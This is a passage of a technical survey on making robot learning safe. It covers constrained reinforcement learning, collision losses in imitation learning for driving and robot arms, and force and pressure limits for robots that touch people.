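A policy that meets the limit exactly can still be dangerous. Suppose the limit is 1 collision per 100 runs, and a child steps out from behind a parked van in 1 run in 100. A policy that hits the child every time but nothing else meets the limit.

Ray and colleagues mention two alternatives to limiting the average. A chance constraint limits the probability that a run's total cost reaches some value $C$:

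$$\Pr\Big(\sum_t c_t \ge C\Big) \le p .$$

With a cost of 1 per collision and $C = 1$, this limits the probability of at least one collision. The same training loop can enforce this limit if the first collision in a run has a cost of 1 and later ones have a cost of 0, because the expected cost of a run then equals the probability of a collision. The network that predicts future cost needs information about whether a collision has already happened.

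Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average total cost over the worst share $\alpha$ of runs. For a total cost $C_{\text{run}}$, it equals

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_z \Big\{ z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C_{\text{run}} - z)\big] \Big\}.$$

The best $z$ is the cost that separates the worst share of runs from the rest. The formula lets a training algorithm adjust $z$ along with the policy instead of sorting all the runs.

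These measures can rank policies differently. Compare two policies that each cause ten collisions in 100 runs:

| Measure | Ten runs with one collision each | One run with ten collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per run | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of any collision | 10% | 1% |
| CVaR, worst 5% of runs | 1 | 2 |

A chance constraint favours concentrating the collisions in one run, while CVaR favours spreading them out.

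Neither a chance constraint nor a CVaR limit is certain to protect the child. The policy that always hits the child has a collision probability of 1%, so it meets a chance constraint of 1%. Its CVaR over the worst 5% of runs is only 0.2, because four out of five of those runs have no collision. Over the worst 1% of runs, its CVaR is 1, so a limit of 0.5 would rule it out. But if each update uses 32 runs, only about one update in four includes a run with the child, and the CVaR estimate is very noisy. A designer who knows about the situation can simulate it more often and give it its own limit and multiplier.

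### Safety Gym and early navigation results

Ray and colleagues compared several constrained methods in 18 environments from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks. The environments combined three robots (a simple point robot, a wheeled car and a four-legged robot), three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box) and two densities of obstacles. The layout changed at random for every run. A step was unsafe if, for example, the robot touched a vase or entered a marked hazard zone, and the limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step run.

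The experiments added multipliers to PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that restrict how much each update changes the policy. The table gives averages over three training runs per environment, relative to unconstrained PPO. Excess cost is the cost above the limit.

| Method | Reward | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 |
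| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The multiplier methods came close to meeting the limit, while CPO removed only about 40% of the excess over it. This result contradicted the original CPO paper. Ray and colleagues attributed it to approximation errors in harder environments. They tuned each class of algorithm by hand and left out a learned failure predictor that the original CPO experiments used, so CPO might do better with other settings.

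The multiplier methods met the limit but lost a lot of reward. With the four-legged robot, they reached at most 5% of the reward earned without the constraint, so the robot stayed within its budget but didn't learn the tasks. The limit was also lenient, allowing 2.5% of steps to be unsafe.

A constraint controls only what its cost measures. Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Safety Constraints in Autonomous Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car with and without a multiplier. The cost was the car's speed whenever an obstacle was within 0.5 m. The constraint raised the average minimum clearance on successful runs from 0.61 m to 0.67 m, but the collision rate fell only from 3.75% to 3.5%, a difference of one run in 400. The success rate fell from 96.25% to 94.5%, and in the remaining 2% of runs the constrained car stopped without colliding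 or reaching its goal.

A tight budget can also prevent a policy from exploring far enough to find distant goals. *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by training a second network to suggest intermediate goals, using states that the constrained policy had already visited. They reported an average collision rate of 3% and a success rate above 80% across several simulated robots. Their multiplier responds to a network's prediction of future cost, so if the prediction is too low, the multiplier can fall while the policy is over budget.

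### Vision-language-action models

Newer work applies multipliers to vision-language-action models, policies that turn images and instructions into actions. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from a policy that had learned household tasks by imitation and trained it further in simulated homes. It counted unsafe events, such as getting stuck in a corner, hitting an obstacle that had just left the camera's view, and knocking over fragile objects. It set the limit at 20% of the count for FLaRe, a method that trains only for task success. For finding an object, the limit was about 2.3 events per run.

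Each cell gives the success rate and the average cost per run:

| Training | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only (FLaRe) | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| FLaRe with cost subtracted from reward | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
| Multiplier (SafeVLA) | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Summed over the three tasks, the cost was 84% lower than FLaRe's, and success rates were slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues also tried several fixed penalty weights, and none that met the limit had as high a success rate as the multiplier. It is less clear whether the policy met its limit on the hardest task, because one table in the paper gives a cost of 8.1 and another gives 9.0, and 20% of FLaRe's test cost falls between them at 8.7.

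The cost usually fell below the limit within a million training steps and then stayed stable, so oscillation wasn't a serious problem here. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues divided each policy update by $1 + \lambda$, which keeps a large multiplier from causing large updates. PID control made no consistent difference. It lowered the cost when finding an object from 1.9 to 1.6 but raised the cost when picking one up from 0.4 to 2.3.

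The method limits the total cost, so one kind of violation can become more common while the total falls. In a breakdown by type, the total was 12.0 for FLaRe and 1.8 for SafeVLA, but the cost from touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove, rose from 0.020 to 0.065 per run. Those numbers are small enough that the rise could be due to chance. The method also assigns every event the same cost, however much harm it would do.

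The limit applies to the training distribution. When the researchers changed the colours, lighting and materials in the test homes, the cost on the object-finding task rose to 3.2, above the training limit of 2.3. A policy trained in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards had a cost of 5.0 in the full test. *VLSA* argues that this kind of training provides no explicit mechanism to enforce a safety boundary once the robot is running. Zhang and colleagues transferred a policy to a real two-armed robot and reported effective obstacle avoidance, but gave no collision rate.

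In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) retested SafeVLA's method, counting a run as a success only if the robot reached its goal without any violation. On household navigation, the success rate was 59%, with an average cost of 1.8. Zhang and colleagues had reported 86.5% at almost the same cost, without counting violations against success. If the two policies behaved alike, more than a quarter of runs reached the goal but committed at least one violation.

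ShieldVLA replaces the expected sum of costs with an estimate of the worst moment still to come. If $\ell(s)$ is a safety margin that is negative when the state breaks a rule, a network learns to approximate

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \ell(s_t),$$

which is negative if the state is irrecoverable or already breaks the rule. Where the network predicts that the policy's action keeps the robot safe, training uses only the task reward. Elsewhere, training only tries to increase the predicted margin. A multiplier still sets the strength of that safety update. The margins come from a vision-language model that scores images for things like closeness to obstacles, so nobody has to label every step.

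Each cell gives the share of 200 runs that reached the goal without a violation, and the average cost per run. Costs are comparable only within a row.

| Simulated task | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Car seen from above | 22%, 2.7 | 32%, 1.3 |
| Wheeled robot indoors | 34%, 14.6 | 54%, 6.9 |
| Household navigation | 59%, 1.8 | 68%, 1.4 |
| Household find and pick up | 34%, 9.0 | 49%, 5.5 |
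| Arm reaching near a cylinder | 34%, 13.4 | 45%, 3.5 |

ShieldVLA did better on every task, but even on its best task about a third of its runs failed or broke a rule. The paper claims an average cost reduction of 57%, but its own figures give 47% if each task counts equally and 55% if the costs are added together.

ShieldVLA's better safety signal seems to explain most of its reduction in cost, and switching between the two objectives explains its higher success rate. Tayal and Nambi credit the gains to the switching, but they also tested the indoor wheeled robot without it, using the output of the network that predicts safety as an ordinary penalty with a multiplier. The cost was 7.8, close to ShieldVLA's 6.9 and far below SafeVLA's 14.6, but only 33% of runs succeeded, compared with 54% for ShieldVLA.

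A policy trained with any of these methods has to commit violations to learn from them, which is a serious problem outside a simulator. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that trial runs on physical robots are expensive and that unsafe exploration has physical consequences. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the policy inside a learned video model, which predicts what the cameras would see after each action. The algorithm estimates collision risk from the model's internal representation. The violations can then happen in simulated runs instead of on a robot. However, the budget applies to predicted collisions, so a policy can meet it and still hit something the model failed to predict.

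## Adding a collision loss to imitation learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy crashes often enough during training to learn from its crashes, but a policy that imitates an expert has almost no collisions to learn from, because the expert rarely hits anything. A collision loss is easy to add to the imitation loss, but it soon stops affecting training because there are no collisions left to penalize.

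Suppose an expert driver passes parked cars with 1 m to spare, and the collision loss is positive only on contact. At the start of training, some of the network's predicted paths hit parked cars, so the collision loss has an effect. Once the predictions are within 20 cm of the expert's path, none of them touches a car. The collision loss and its gradient are then zero on every training example, so raising its weight changes nothing. If the policy later drifts towards a parked car, neither the imitation loss nor the collision loss has trained it for that situation.

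Designers therefore have to put near-collisions into the training data, and several experiments suggest that this matters at least as much as the loss.

### Artificial collisions in ChauffeurNet

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) trained a driving policy for Waymo on about 26 million examples, equivalent to 60 days of continuous driving. A separate perception system draws the surroundings as top-down images, with other road users as boxes. The policy uses these instead of raw camera images to predict where the car should be at ten moments over the next two seconds. A program can move the car within a recorded scene and redraw the images, which is much harder to do with camera footage.

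For each of the ten moments, the network also outputs a map $B$ of the probability that the car covers each pixel. The collision loss is a version of the overlap cost that uses these probabilities:

$$L_{\text{col}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B(x,y)\,O(x,y).$$

$O$ is 1 at pixels that another road user occupies at that moment and 0 elsewhere, and the image is $W$ by $H$ pixels. Bansal and colleagues recognised that with recorded driving alone, this loss would be effective only in the initial rounds of training. They therefore altered some of the recorded trajectories:

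1. Keep the start and end of the trajectory fixed.
2. Move the car near the midpoint by up to 0.5 m along each axis, and turn it by up to 60°.
3. Fit a smooth path through the three points, and discard it if it bends too sharply.
4. Keep the path even if it hits another vehicle or leaves the road.

The second half of an altered path shows the policy how to return to its lane after drifting. If the altered path hits something, a network that follows it predicts an overlap, which makes the collision loss positive again. The altered examples had a tenth of the normal weight in training, to keep the policy from learning to swerve.

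The alterations have to be sized to suit the expert's usual clearance. Moving the car 0.5 m sideways doesn't make it collide with a parked car 1 m away. Turning it has more effect, since a 30° turn about the centre of a car 4.5 m long and 2 m wide moves its outermost corner about 1 m further to the side.

### Imitation dropout

When an altered path runs into a parked car, the imitation loss trains the network to copy the path, while the collision loss penalizes the network for doing so. Bansal and colleagues tried two ways of weakening the imitation loss. One halved its weight on every example. The other, imitation dropout, set its weight to zero on a random half of the examples and left it at 1 on the rest.

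The remaining losses, called environment losses, included the collision loss, a similar loss for leaving the road, and a loss for straying from the shape of the target path. Two more losses trained the network to predict the road area and the movements of other road users.

The paper compared five versions of the policy in closed-loop tests, in which the policy's own actions determine what it observes next. One simulated test placed a parked car at the side of a two-way street, with four locations and five starting speeds. Another started the policy's car off course as it approached a bend. Each test had 20 scenarios.

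| Version | Collisions with parked car | Recovery from starting off course |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | about half | none |
| Altered trajectories added | about half | at least half |
| Environment losses also added | about half | at least half |
| Same, with imitation weight halved | about half | all |
| Same, with imitation dropout instead | 10% | all |

The 10% represents two collisions. Bansal and colleagues warn against reading it as an absolute measure of performance, because in some scenarios the car approached too fast to get around the obstacle.

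Adding the environment losses made no clear difference to collisions with the parked car until dropout weakened the imitation loss. The experiment can't show how much the collision loss contributed, because all the environment losses were added at once and every version with them also used the altered trajectories.

The advantage of dropout is hard to explain. Randomly dropping the imitation loss on half the examples gives, on average, the same objective as halving its weight. Any real difference must come from how training proceeds, and some of the observed difference could be chance. In a third test, where the car had to slow down behind a slower one, halving the weight worked better. The dropout version tried to get around the slow car in the two most extreme scenarios and grazed the edge of the road.

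Bansal and colleagues also ran an open-loop test, which compares the policy's predictions with the expert's recorded path without letting the policy drive. On 10,000 examples, the imitation-only version had smaller errors than the dropout version, which makes sense because it was trained only to copy the expert. A designer choosing between them by open-loop error would therefore have picked the imitation-only version, even though it hit the parked car about half the time.

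The dropout version also drove a real car. Bansal and colleagues report that it behaved as it did in simulation, but they give no collision rate and say it was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

### Using the policy's own mistakes

Random alterations may not resemble the mistakes a policy makes. In *Exploring Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving with Feedback Synthesizer and Differentiable Rasterization*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues at Baidu (2021) addressed this by running a trained policy for one second from a recorded state, so that the car drifted as it tended to under that policy. A program then fitted a smooth path back towards the expert's trajectory, and they retrained the policy with these examples included.

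The closed-loop test had 70 simulated scenarios, each lasting 30 to 90 seconds. To pass, the car had to arrive in time without a collision or any other violation, such as speeding or leaving the road. The imitation-only policy passed 11 scenarios. Adding random alterations and losses for collisions and other violations raised the number to 38. An attention module, which helps the network focus on relevant parts of the scene, raised it to 39, and the examples of the policy's own drift raised it to 49.

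In *Urban Driver*, Scheel, Bergamini and colleagues (2021) tested training with altered trajectories but no collision loss. They ran policies in closed loop on 3,600 recorded drives of 25 seconds each, with the other road users replaying their recorded movements. Pure imitation led to about 1,470 collisions per 1,000 miles, and training with altered trajectories reduced this by two-thirds, to about 480. Both rates are inflated because the replayed vehicles can't react, and most of the collisions were from behind.

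A collision loss can also penalize near-collisions. Zhou and colleagues represented the car as three blurred ellipses whose edges extended beyond its body, so a near miss added to the loss, as it would with a margin. When they cut the blur off at the edge of the car, the policy passed 34 scenarios instead of 39, a difference small enough to be chance.

### Motion Policy Networks

In *Motion Policy Networks*, Fishman, Murali and colleagues (2022) trained a policy for a robot arm and measured the effect of the collision loss separately. They used a planner to solve 3.27 million problems in simulated scenes with tables, shelves and drawers. The policy takes in a point cloud, which is a set of points on the surrounding surfaces, and predicts the next small movement of the arm's seven joints.

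The imitation loss compares the positions of 1,024 points on the arm's surface after the predicted movement with their positions after the expert's movement. The collision loss is a hinge on signed distance with no margin, so it penalizes only points that end up inside an obstacle. It uses exact distances from the simulator, but the policy doesn't need those distances after training. Fishman and colleagues also added random noise to the joint angles, so that the policy trained on states slightly off the expert's path.

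In closed-loop tests on 1,800 new simulated problems of the kind the training planner could solve, the arm collided on 0.89% of problems when the policy was trained with the collision loss and 2.11% when it was trained without it, or about 16 problems instead of 38. The loss added no computation at run time. These rates may miss some slight contacts, because a run counted as a collision only if several collision checkers all agreed.

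The choice of imitation loss had a similar effect. When Fishman and colleagues computed the loss on joint angles instead of surface points, the collision rate was 2.39%. If the hand is 80 cm from the shoulder, a 1° error at the shoulder moves it by 1.4 cm, while the same error at the wrist moves it much less. A loss on joint angles penalises both errors equally, but a loss on surface points penalises the shoulder error more.

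The low collision rate applied only to familiar kinds of problems:

| Test problems | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Solvable by the training planner | 0.89% |
| Solvable by a different planner | 11% |
| Target position itself in collision | 64.25% |

The training planner could solve only about half of the problems that the other planner could. If the policy's collision rate was about 1% on that half, it must have been about 21% on the rest. When Fishman and colleagues trained a policy on the other planner's solutions, it reached the target more often but collided on 22% of the problems. They attribute these collisions to less consistent demonstrations, since that planner could solve similar problems with quite different movements.

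In the last row, the target was inside a table or another object. Every training problem had a solution, so the training data had no examples in which avoiding a collision meant not reaching the target.

The policy also had trouble with obstacles that were hidden from the camera or moving. Using a single camera view instead of points from the whole scene raised the collision rate from 0.94% to 3.06% on problems that both planners could solve. In another test, Fishman and colleagues took problems that the policy had solved with a stationary block on the table and made the block move. The policy solved 88.1% of them when the block moved slowly and 28.3% when it moved fast.

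### A wider margin

Chen, Bi and colleagues (2025) gave the collision loss in *SAMP* a 9 cm margin. They also placed checking points in the space around the arm, arguing that surface points alone provide little near-collision experience along an expert's path. A point 5 cm outside the arm can add to the loss when that part of the arm is still 14 cm from an obstacle, so more training examples have a collision gradient.

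Chen and colleagues wanted points further from the arm to count for less, but with their settings and distances in metres, the weight falls only from 1.02 at the arm's surface to 0.92 at 10 cm. The loss therefore penalises an obstacle near a point 10 cm from the arm almost as heavily as one equally near the surface, which could discourage the arm from entering narrow openings.

In closed-loop simulation in unseen scenes, the arm collided in 7% of runs with SAMP, compared with 16% with Motion Policy Networks. The two methods differ in their input as well as their collision loss, since SAMP also receives a grid of distances to obstacles. Refining this grid from 40 to 160 points per side cut SAMP's collision rate from 15% to 7%. Training without the collision loss progressed faster at first but led to a noticeably lower success rate. Chen and colleagues show this only as a curve of success during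 training, so the loss's effect on collisions is unknown.

### Corrected movements instead of a loss

In *Deep Reactive Policy*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced collisions without a collision loss. They first trained a policy to imitate 10 million planned trajectories. This policy still had frequent minor collisions, partly because its errors accumulated and partly because the planned trajectories ignored the arm's dynamics.

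A controller with access to the exact shape of every obstacle then corrected the policy's proposed movements in simulation. The policy, which receives only a point cloud, was trained to output the corrected movements directly. After every 10,000 training steps, the improved policy replaced the one generating the proposals, and the process repeated.

In closed-loop simulation with stationary obstacles, this raised the success rate from 58.25% to 84.60%. A corrected movement carries more information than the gradient of a hinge loss. The gradient only pushes parts of the arm away from the obstacle when they are too close, while the controller supplies a complete movement that continues towards the target and respects acceleration limits. Yang and colleagues didn't test a collision loss on the same policy, so it isn't clear which approach works better.

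They also included training examples with a blocked target, in which the expert stopped as close to the target as it could without colliding. In closed-loop tests with blocked targets, the policy succeeded 67% of the time in simulation and 93% on a real arm. These results aren't directly comparable with the 64.25% collision rate of Motion Policy Networks because the measures and scenes differ. But they suggest that a policy can learn to stop short if the training data include such cases.

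Training included no moving obstacles, and the policy succeeded in only 32% of simulated runs when obstacles moved around the arm. A separate module that shifted the target away from approaching obstacles at run time raised the success rate to 75.5%.

New scenes remain a problem for learned planners in general. Motion Policy Networks succeeded in only 2.5% of Yang and colleagues' simulated tests with stationary obstacles. In *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators*, Soleymanzadeh, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2026) reviewed work since 2018 and found that learned planners do well on problems like those in their training data but struggle with others. One reason they give is that a small change in the surroundings can greatly change which joint angles are free of collisions. They also note that such planners are hard to prove safe.

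### Choosing the weight

ChauffeurNet gave both groups of losses a weight of 1 in the version with altered trajectories and environment losses. A car 4.5 m by 2 m covers about 225 of the image's 160,000 pixels, so completely overlapping another car of that size adds at most 0.0014 to the loss at each moment. If the network gives the correct position a probability of one half, the position loss is 0.69, about 500 times as much. Training depends on gradients, so this ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that equal weights didn't give the two losses equal influence.

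Scheel and colleagues tried several collision weights. Their policy trained by driving in a simulator built from recorded data, and its loss was the distance from the expert's position plus a weighted collision term. The collision term represented each vehicle as three circles. For the pair of circles that overlapped most, it was

$$1 - \frac{d}{r_1 + r_2},$$

where $d$ is the distance between their centres and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their radii.

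They compared this policy with two others. One used altered trajectories, as ChauffeurNet did. The other, called multi-step prediction, also trained on states it reached by itself, but its gradient didn't account for how an action affects later states. Each cell gives collisions and uncomfortable accelerations (above 3 m/s²) per 1,000 miles, from closed-loop tests on replayed recordings:

| Collision weight | Altered trajectories | Multi-step prediction | Urban Driver |
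|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 772; 601,000 | 1,654; 188,000 | 2,055; 205,000 |
| 1,000 | 264; 859,000 | 612; 389,000 | 765; 258,000 |
| 10,000 | 568; 943,000 | 380; 600,000 | 669; 509,000 |

A weight of 1,000 cut collisions by almost two-thirds for all three policies. Raising it to 10,000 cut them further for two policies but more than doubled them for the one trained on altered trajectories. Scheel and colleagues don't explain this increase. Harsher driving may have contributed, because uncomfortable accelerations increased each time the weight was raised, and a replayed vehicle can't slow down when the car ahead brakes suddenly.

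Changing the training states had a larger effect than any of these weights. Urban Driver's training discarded the early steps of each simulated drive, which stay close to the expert's path. It discarded the first 5 steps in the sweep and the first 20 in the main experiment. With no collision loss, the collision rate was 2,055 per 1,000 miles in the sweep and 162 in the main experiment.

A collision weight of 1,000 may be reasonable if overlaps are rare in training. If the two radii add up to 2 m, moving 1 m away from the other vehicle lowers the collision term by 0.5, while moving 1 m away from the expert's position raises the imitation loss by 1. A weight of 2 is therefore enough to balance them in a single example with an overlap. But if only one example in 1,000 has an overlap, the collision term supplies a third of the combined gradient, averaged over all examples, at a weight of 1,000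 and five-sixths at 10,000. Most training batches still have no collision gradient, while a few have a very large one, which can make training unstable. Adding more near-collisions to the training data lets the designer use a smaller weight and spreads its effect more evenly.

### A procedure for adding the loss

These results suggest an order of work for a designer with an imitation policy and a collision loss:

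1. **Create near-collisions.** Alter recorded states, or run the current policy and collect the states it drifts into. Add cases with a blocked target. Once the imitation loss has levelled off, count the training examples on which the collision loss is above zero. If there are hardly any, use larger alterations or a wider margin before touching the weight. If an altered path itself hits an obstacle, replace it with a corrected path or drop the imitation loss for that example.

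2. **Inspect each loss's share of the gradient.** Compute the gradients $g_{\text{imit}}$ and $g_{\text{col}}$ separately on the same batch. With a collision weight $w$, the collision loss has a share of
$$\frac{w\lVert g_{\text{col}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{imit}}\rVert + w\lVert g_{\text{col}}\rVert}.$$
Look at this share over many batches, because an average can hide a few huge values. A share near zero on every batch means that the loss does almost nothing, while a share near one on most batches means that the policy is barely learning the task. If the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, check whether the imitation targets themselves run into obstacles.

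3. **Sweep the weight.** Start with zero, which shows what the new data achieve without the loss, and then try values a factor of three to ten apart. Train more than one policy at each weight, since results vary between runs. Compare them in closed-loop tests on collisions, task success and smoothness, because open-loop error favours the policy that copies the expert most closely.

4. **Test outside the training scenes.** Use new layouts, blocked targets, moving obstacles and partly hidden ones, and report each collision rate separately. With the rates of Motion Policy Networks, a mix of 95% familiar problems and 5% blocked targets would give an overall collision rate of about 4%, and the blocked targets would account for nearly four-fifths of the collisions.

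## Limiting force in tasks that require contact

Penalizing all contact is wrong for a robot that has to insert a plug, wipe a table or take a screw from someone's hand. A policy could then avoid the penalty only by leaving the plug outside the socket. Removing the collision penalty isn't safe either, because the arm could push the plug in at an angle and break it.

The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as contact-rich if it requires sustained contact in which force and motion strongly affect each other. Examples include peg insertion, grinding and massage, but not ordinary pick-and-place, where the grip stays fixed once the robot holds the object. A safety specification for contact-rich tasks can limit the size of the force, its rate of change and its impulse (force added up over time). These limits can differ between surfaces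 and between stages of the task.

For a robot arm inserting a plug into a socket, a designer might allow up to 30 N of force along the socket's axis and 5 N sideways, and forbid the rest of the arm from touching anything.

### Limits for contact with people

In 2016, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set limits on force and pressure for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. The second part of the standard ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), includes most of that specification's requirements and gives the contact limits in an annex as guidance. Another annex describes how to measure force and pressure with special devices, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026).

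The table shows some of the 2016 limits, as listed in DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers:

| Body part | Force when clamped | Force in a brief impact | Pressure when clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 N | no higher limit | 130 N/cm² |
| Breastbone | 140 N | 280 N | 120 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Back of the non-dominant hand | 140 N | 280 N | 190 N/cm² |

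The pressure limit doubles for a brief impact wherever the force limit does, and a contact fails if it exceeds either one. The review *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) converts a pressure limit into a force limit by multiplying it by the contact area. If a tool touches the back of the hand with an edge of 0.2 cm², the pressure limit allows only 38 N. Above about 0.74 cm², the 140 N force limit is stricter. The same arm can therefore be acceptable with a padded gripper but dangerous with a screwdriver. ISO now applies the word "collaborative" to applications rather than robots.

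The pressure limits come from pain tests on 100 people. DGUV used the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the subjects had begun to feel pain at the listed pressures. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications on injuries, and the doubling for impacts also comes from earlier literature. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes later impact experiments whose results went to the standards committees, so designers should take their numbers from the current edition.

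The first part of ISO 10218 now also defines a Class I robot, whose moving parts weigh at most 10 kg and which can't exceed a speed of 250 mm/s or a force of 50 N. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, calculate that 50 N on the smallest test area, 0.5 cm², gives 100 N/cm², which is below the onset of pain for every body area studied. These limits must come from the robot's physical capability, not its safety software, so a badly trained policy can't exceed them.

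### From a limit to a cost

The simplest force cost is a hinge, as for distance, but on the excess over a limit. To cover force $F$ and pressure $p$ together, a designer can divide each by its limit:

$$c_{\text{force}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{F}{F_{\text{lim}}} - 1,\; \frac{p}{p_{\text{lim}}} - 1\right).$$

If a tool clamps the back of a hand with 60 N over 0.5 cm², the pressure is 120 N/cm² and the cost is zero. With the same force over 0.2 cm², the pressure is 300 N/cm² and the cost is 0.58.

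Another option is to limit energy. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft on contact between machines and people, proposes a maximum of 0.18 J per square centimetre for the mildest group of impacts. An energy penalty is convenient in training because a program can calculate a moving arm's kinetic energy before the arm touches anything.

### Why contact costs are hard to train on

Suppose a rigid arm presses on a surface with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, and the force limit is 20 N:

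| Position relative to the surface | Force | Excess force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm short | 0 N | 0 N |
| 1 mm too far | 10 N | 0 N |
| 2 mm too far | 20 N | 0 N |
| 5 mm too far | 50 N | 30 N |

The excess force has no gradient until the arm has moved 2 mm too far. It then rises by 10 N per millimetre, so a camera error of a few millimetres determines whether the contact is harmless. DGUV's test equipment uses a spring of this stiffness to represent the abdomen. Its spring for the hand is 7.5 times as stiff, so the force reaches the 140 N limit with an error of 1.9 mm.

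Reinforcement learning can work without the gradient, but the force cost still provides no information about a movement until the robot presses too hard. The network that predicts future costs also has to learn a sharp change in cost over a distance that may be too small to show up in its observations.

Simulated forces depend on the contact model. Suppose a 1 kg tool moving at 0.5 m/s hits a fixed surface and stops. The impulse is 0.5 N·s in any simulator. If a rigid-body simulator stops the tool within one time step, it reports an average force of 30 N for a step of 1/60 second and 500 N for a step of 1 millisecond. A policy that meets a 50 N limit at the longer step would exceed it at the shorter one with the same motion. A spring model avoids this dependence on the time step, but the designer has to know the stiffness.

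Peaks can also fall between sensor readings. If the same tool hits a springy surface with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, the force rises to 50 N and falls back to zero in 31 milliseconds. A sensor that reads every 100 milliseconds misses the contact about 69% of the time. One that reads every 20 milliseconds could record a peak as low as 27 N. DGUV recommends at least 1,000 readings per second, which would measure the peak to within 0.1 N here. A policy can still act at a lower rate, as long as the training cost uses the highest force since the policy's last action.

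### Penalising approach speed

A cost on approach speed gives the policy a signal before contact. If a mass $m$ moving at speed $v$ hits a fixed spring of stiffness $k$, all its kinetic energy goes into the spring at the moment of greatest compression. That gives a peak force of

$$F_{\text{peak}} = v\sqrt{mk}.$$

For the 1 kg tool and the 10,000 N/m surface, a 20 N limit allows 0.2 m/s at contact. The stopping-distance cost for a car can be adapted to allow contact at this speed, $v_{\text{lim}}$. With a braking rate $a$ and a distance $d$ to the surface, a suitable version is

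$$c_{\text{speed}} = \max\left(0,\; v^2 - v_{\text{lim}}^2 - 2ad\right).$$

A tool moving at 0.5 m/s with braking of 1 m/s² starts to incur this penalty 10.5 cm away. Like a margin, $d$ should allow for position error.

The permitted speed depends on which part of the body the robot hits. Suppose 5 kg of the arm's mass takes part in the impact and the contact area is large enough that the force limit is stricter than the pressure limit. With DGUV's spring constants and its limits for brief impacts, the arm may hit a hand at up to 0.46 m/s and an abdomen at up to 0.98 m/s. The force on a hand that is free to move away is lower than this calculation gives.

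### Learning stiffness along with motion

Once the tool is in contact, a softer arm reduces the force caused by position errors. Under impedance control, the motors make the arm behave like a spring attached to its commanded position. If that spring has a stiffness of 500 N/m and the surface has a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, their combined stiffness in series is 476 N/m. A command 5 mm beyond the surface then produces 2.4 N, compared with 50 N for a rigid arm.

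An arm this soft is less accurate, since 5 N of friction pushes it 1 cm off course. A policy can therefore output a stiffness for each direction along with the next position. To wipe a table, it can learn to be soft vertically and stiff horizontally. In their survey, Zhang, Dai and colleagues recommend giving such targets to a low-level controller instead of having the policy command motor torques directly.

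Low controller stiffness does little to reduce the first impact, because the arm's mass keeps moving regardless. It also doesn't guarantee a maximum force. The arm will still press too hard if its commanded position is far enough beyond the surface, so the objective must keep the force penalty.

### Separate costs for permitted and forbidden contact

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, trained a policy with two modes. In Protective mode, which the robot uses while carrying things, neither the arm nor its tool may touch anything. In Engage mode, which it uses for picking, the tool may make contact but the arm may not. The costs have separate limits:

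- The body cost is 1 whenever the arm collides.
- The tool cost applies only in Protective mode. It is 1 if any corner of a box around the tool comes within 2.5 cm of an obstacle.
- The speed cost is 1 if the end of the arm moves faster than 0.5 m/s.

Separate limits for the arm and the tool prevent the policy from offsetting arm collisions by using the tool more gently. Lee and colleagues varied the size of the tool box during training, so the policy can adapt to a new tool without retraining.

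Engage mode treats touching a workpiece and touching a hand the same way, and it doesn't penalize force. The speed penalty limits impacts only indirectly, and it has no effect when the arm presses on something without moving. A designer who needs more protection could penalize contact with people in both modes and add the excess-force penalty for the workpiece.

Adding such costs to a policy that already does the task can make it forget how to do it. *PACT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) increases the strength of the costs in stages. The method runs a trained diffusion policy, shifts its sampling steps with the gradient of the safety costs, and trains the policy to reproduce the shifted steps. *PACT* reports an average of 31.0% fewer violations and 30.7% more success across simulated and real tasks, including inserting a graphics card. These averages cover more than one kind of constraint,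 so they don't show how much excess force fell.

### Taking objects from a person's hand

Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, trained an arm in simulation to take small objects from an open palm. They set a limit $F_\tau$ of 50 N, well below DGUV's limit for a clamped hand. The reward for touching with a force $F_N$ was

$$r_s = \begin{cases} F_\tau\left(1 - F_N/F_\tau\right) & \text{if } F_N \le F_\tau,\\ -F_\tau\,(F_N - F_\tau)/F_\tau & \text{if } F_N > F_\tau.\end{cases}$$

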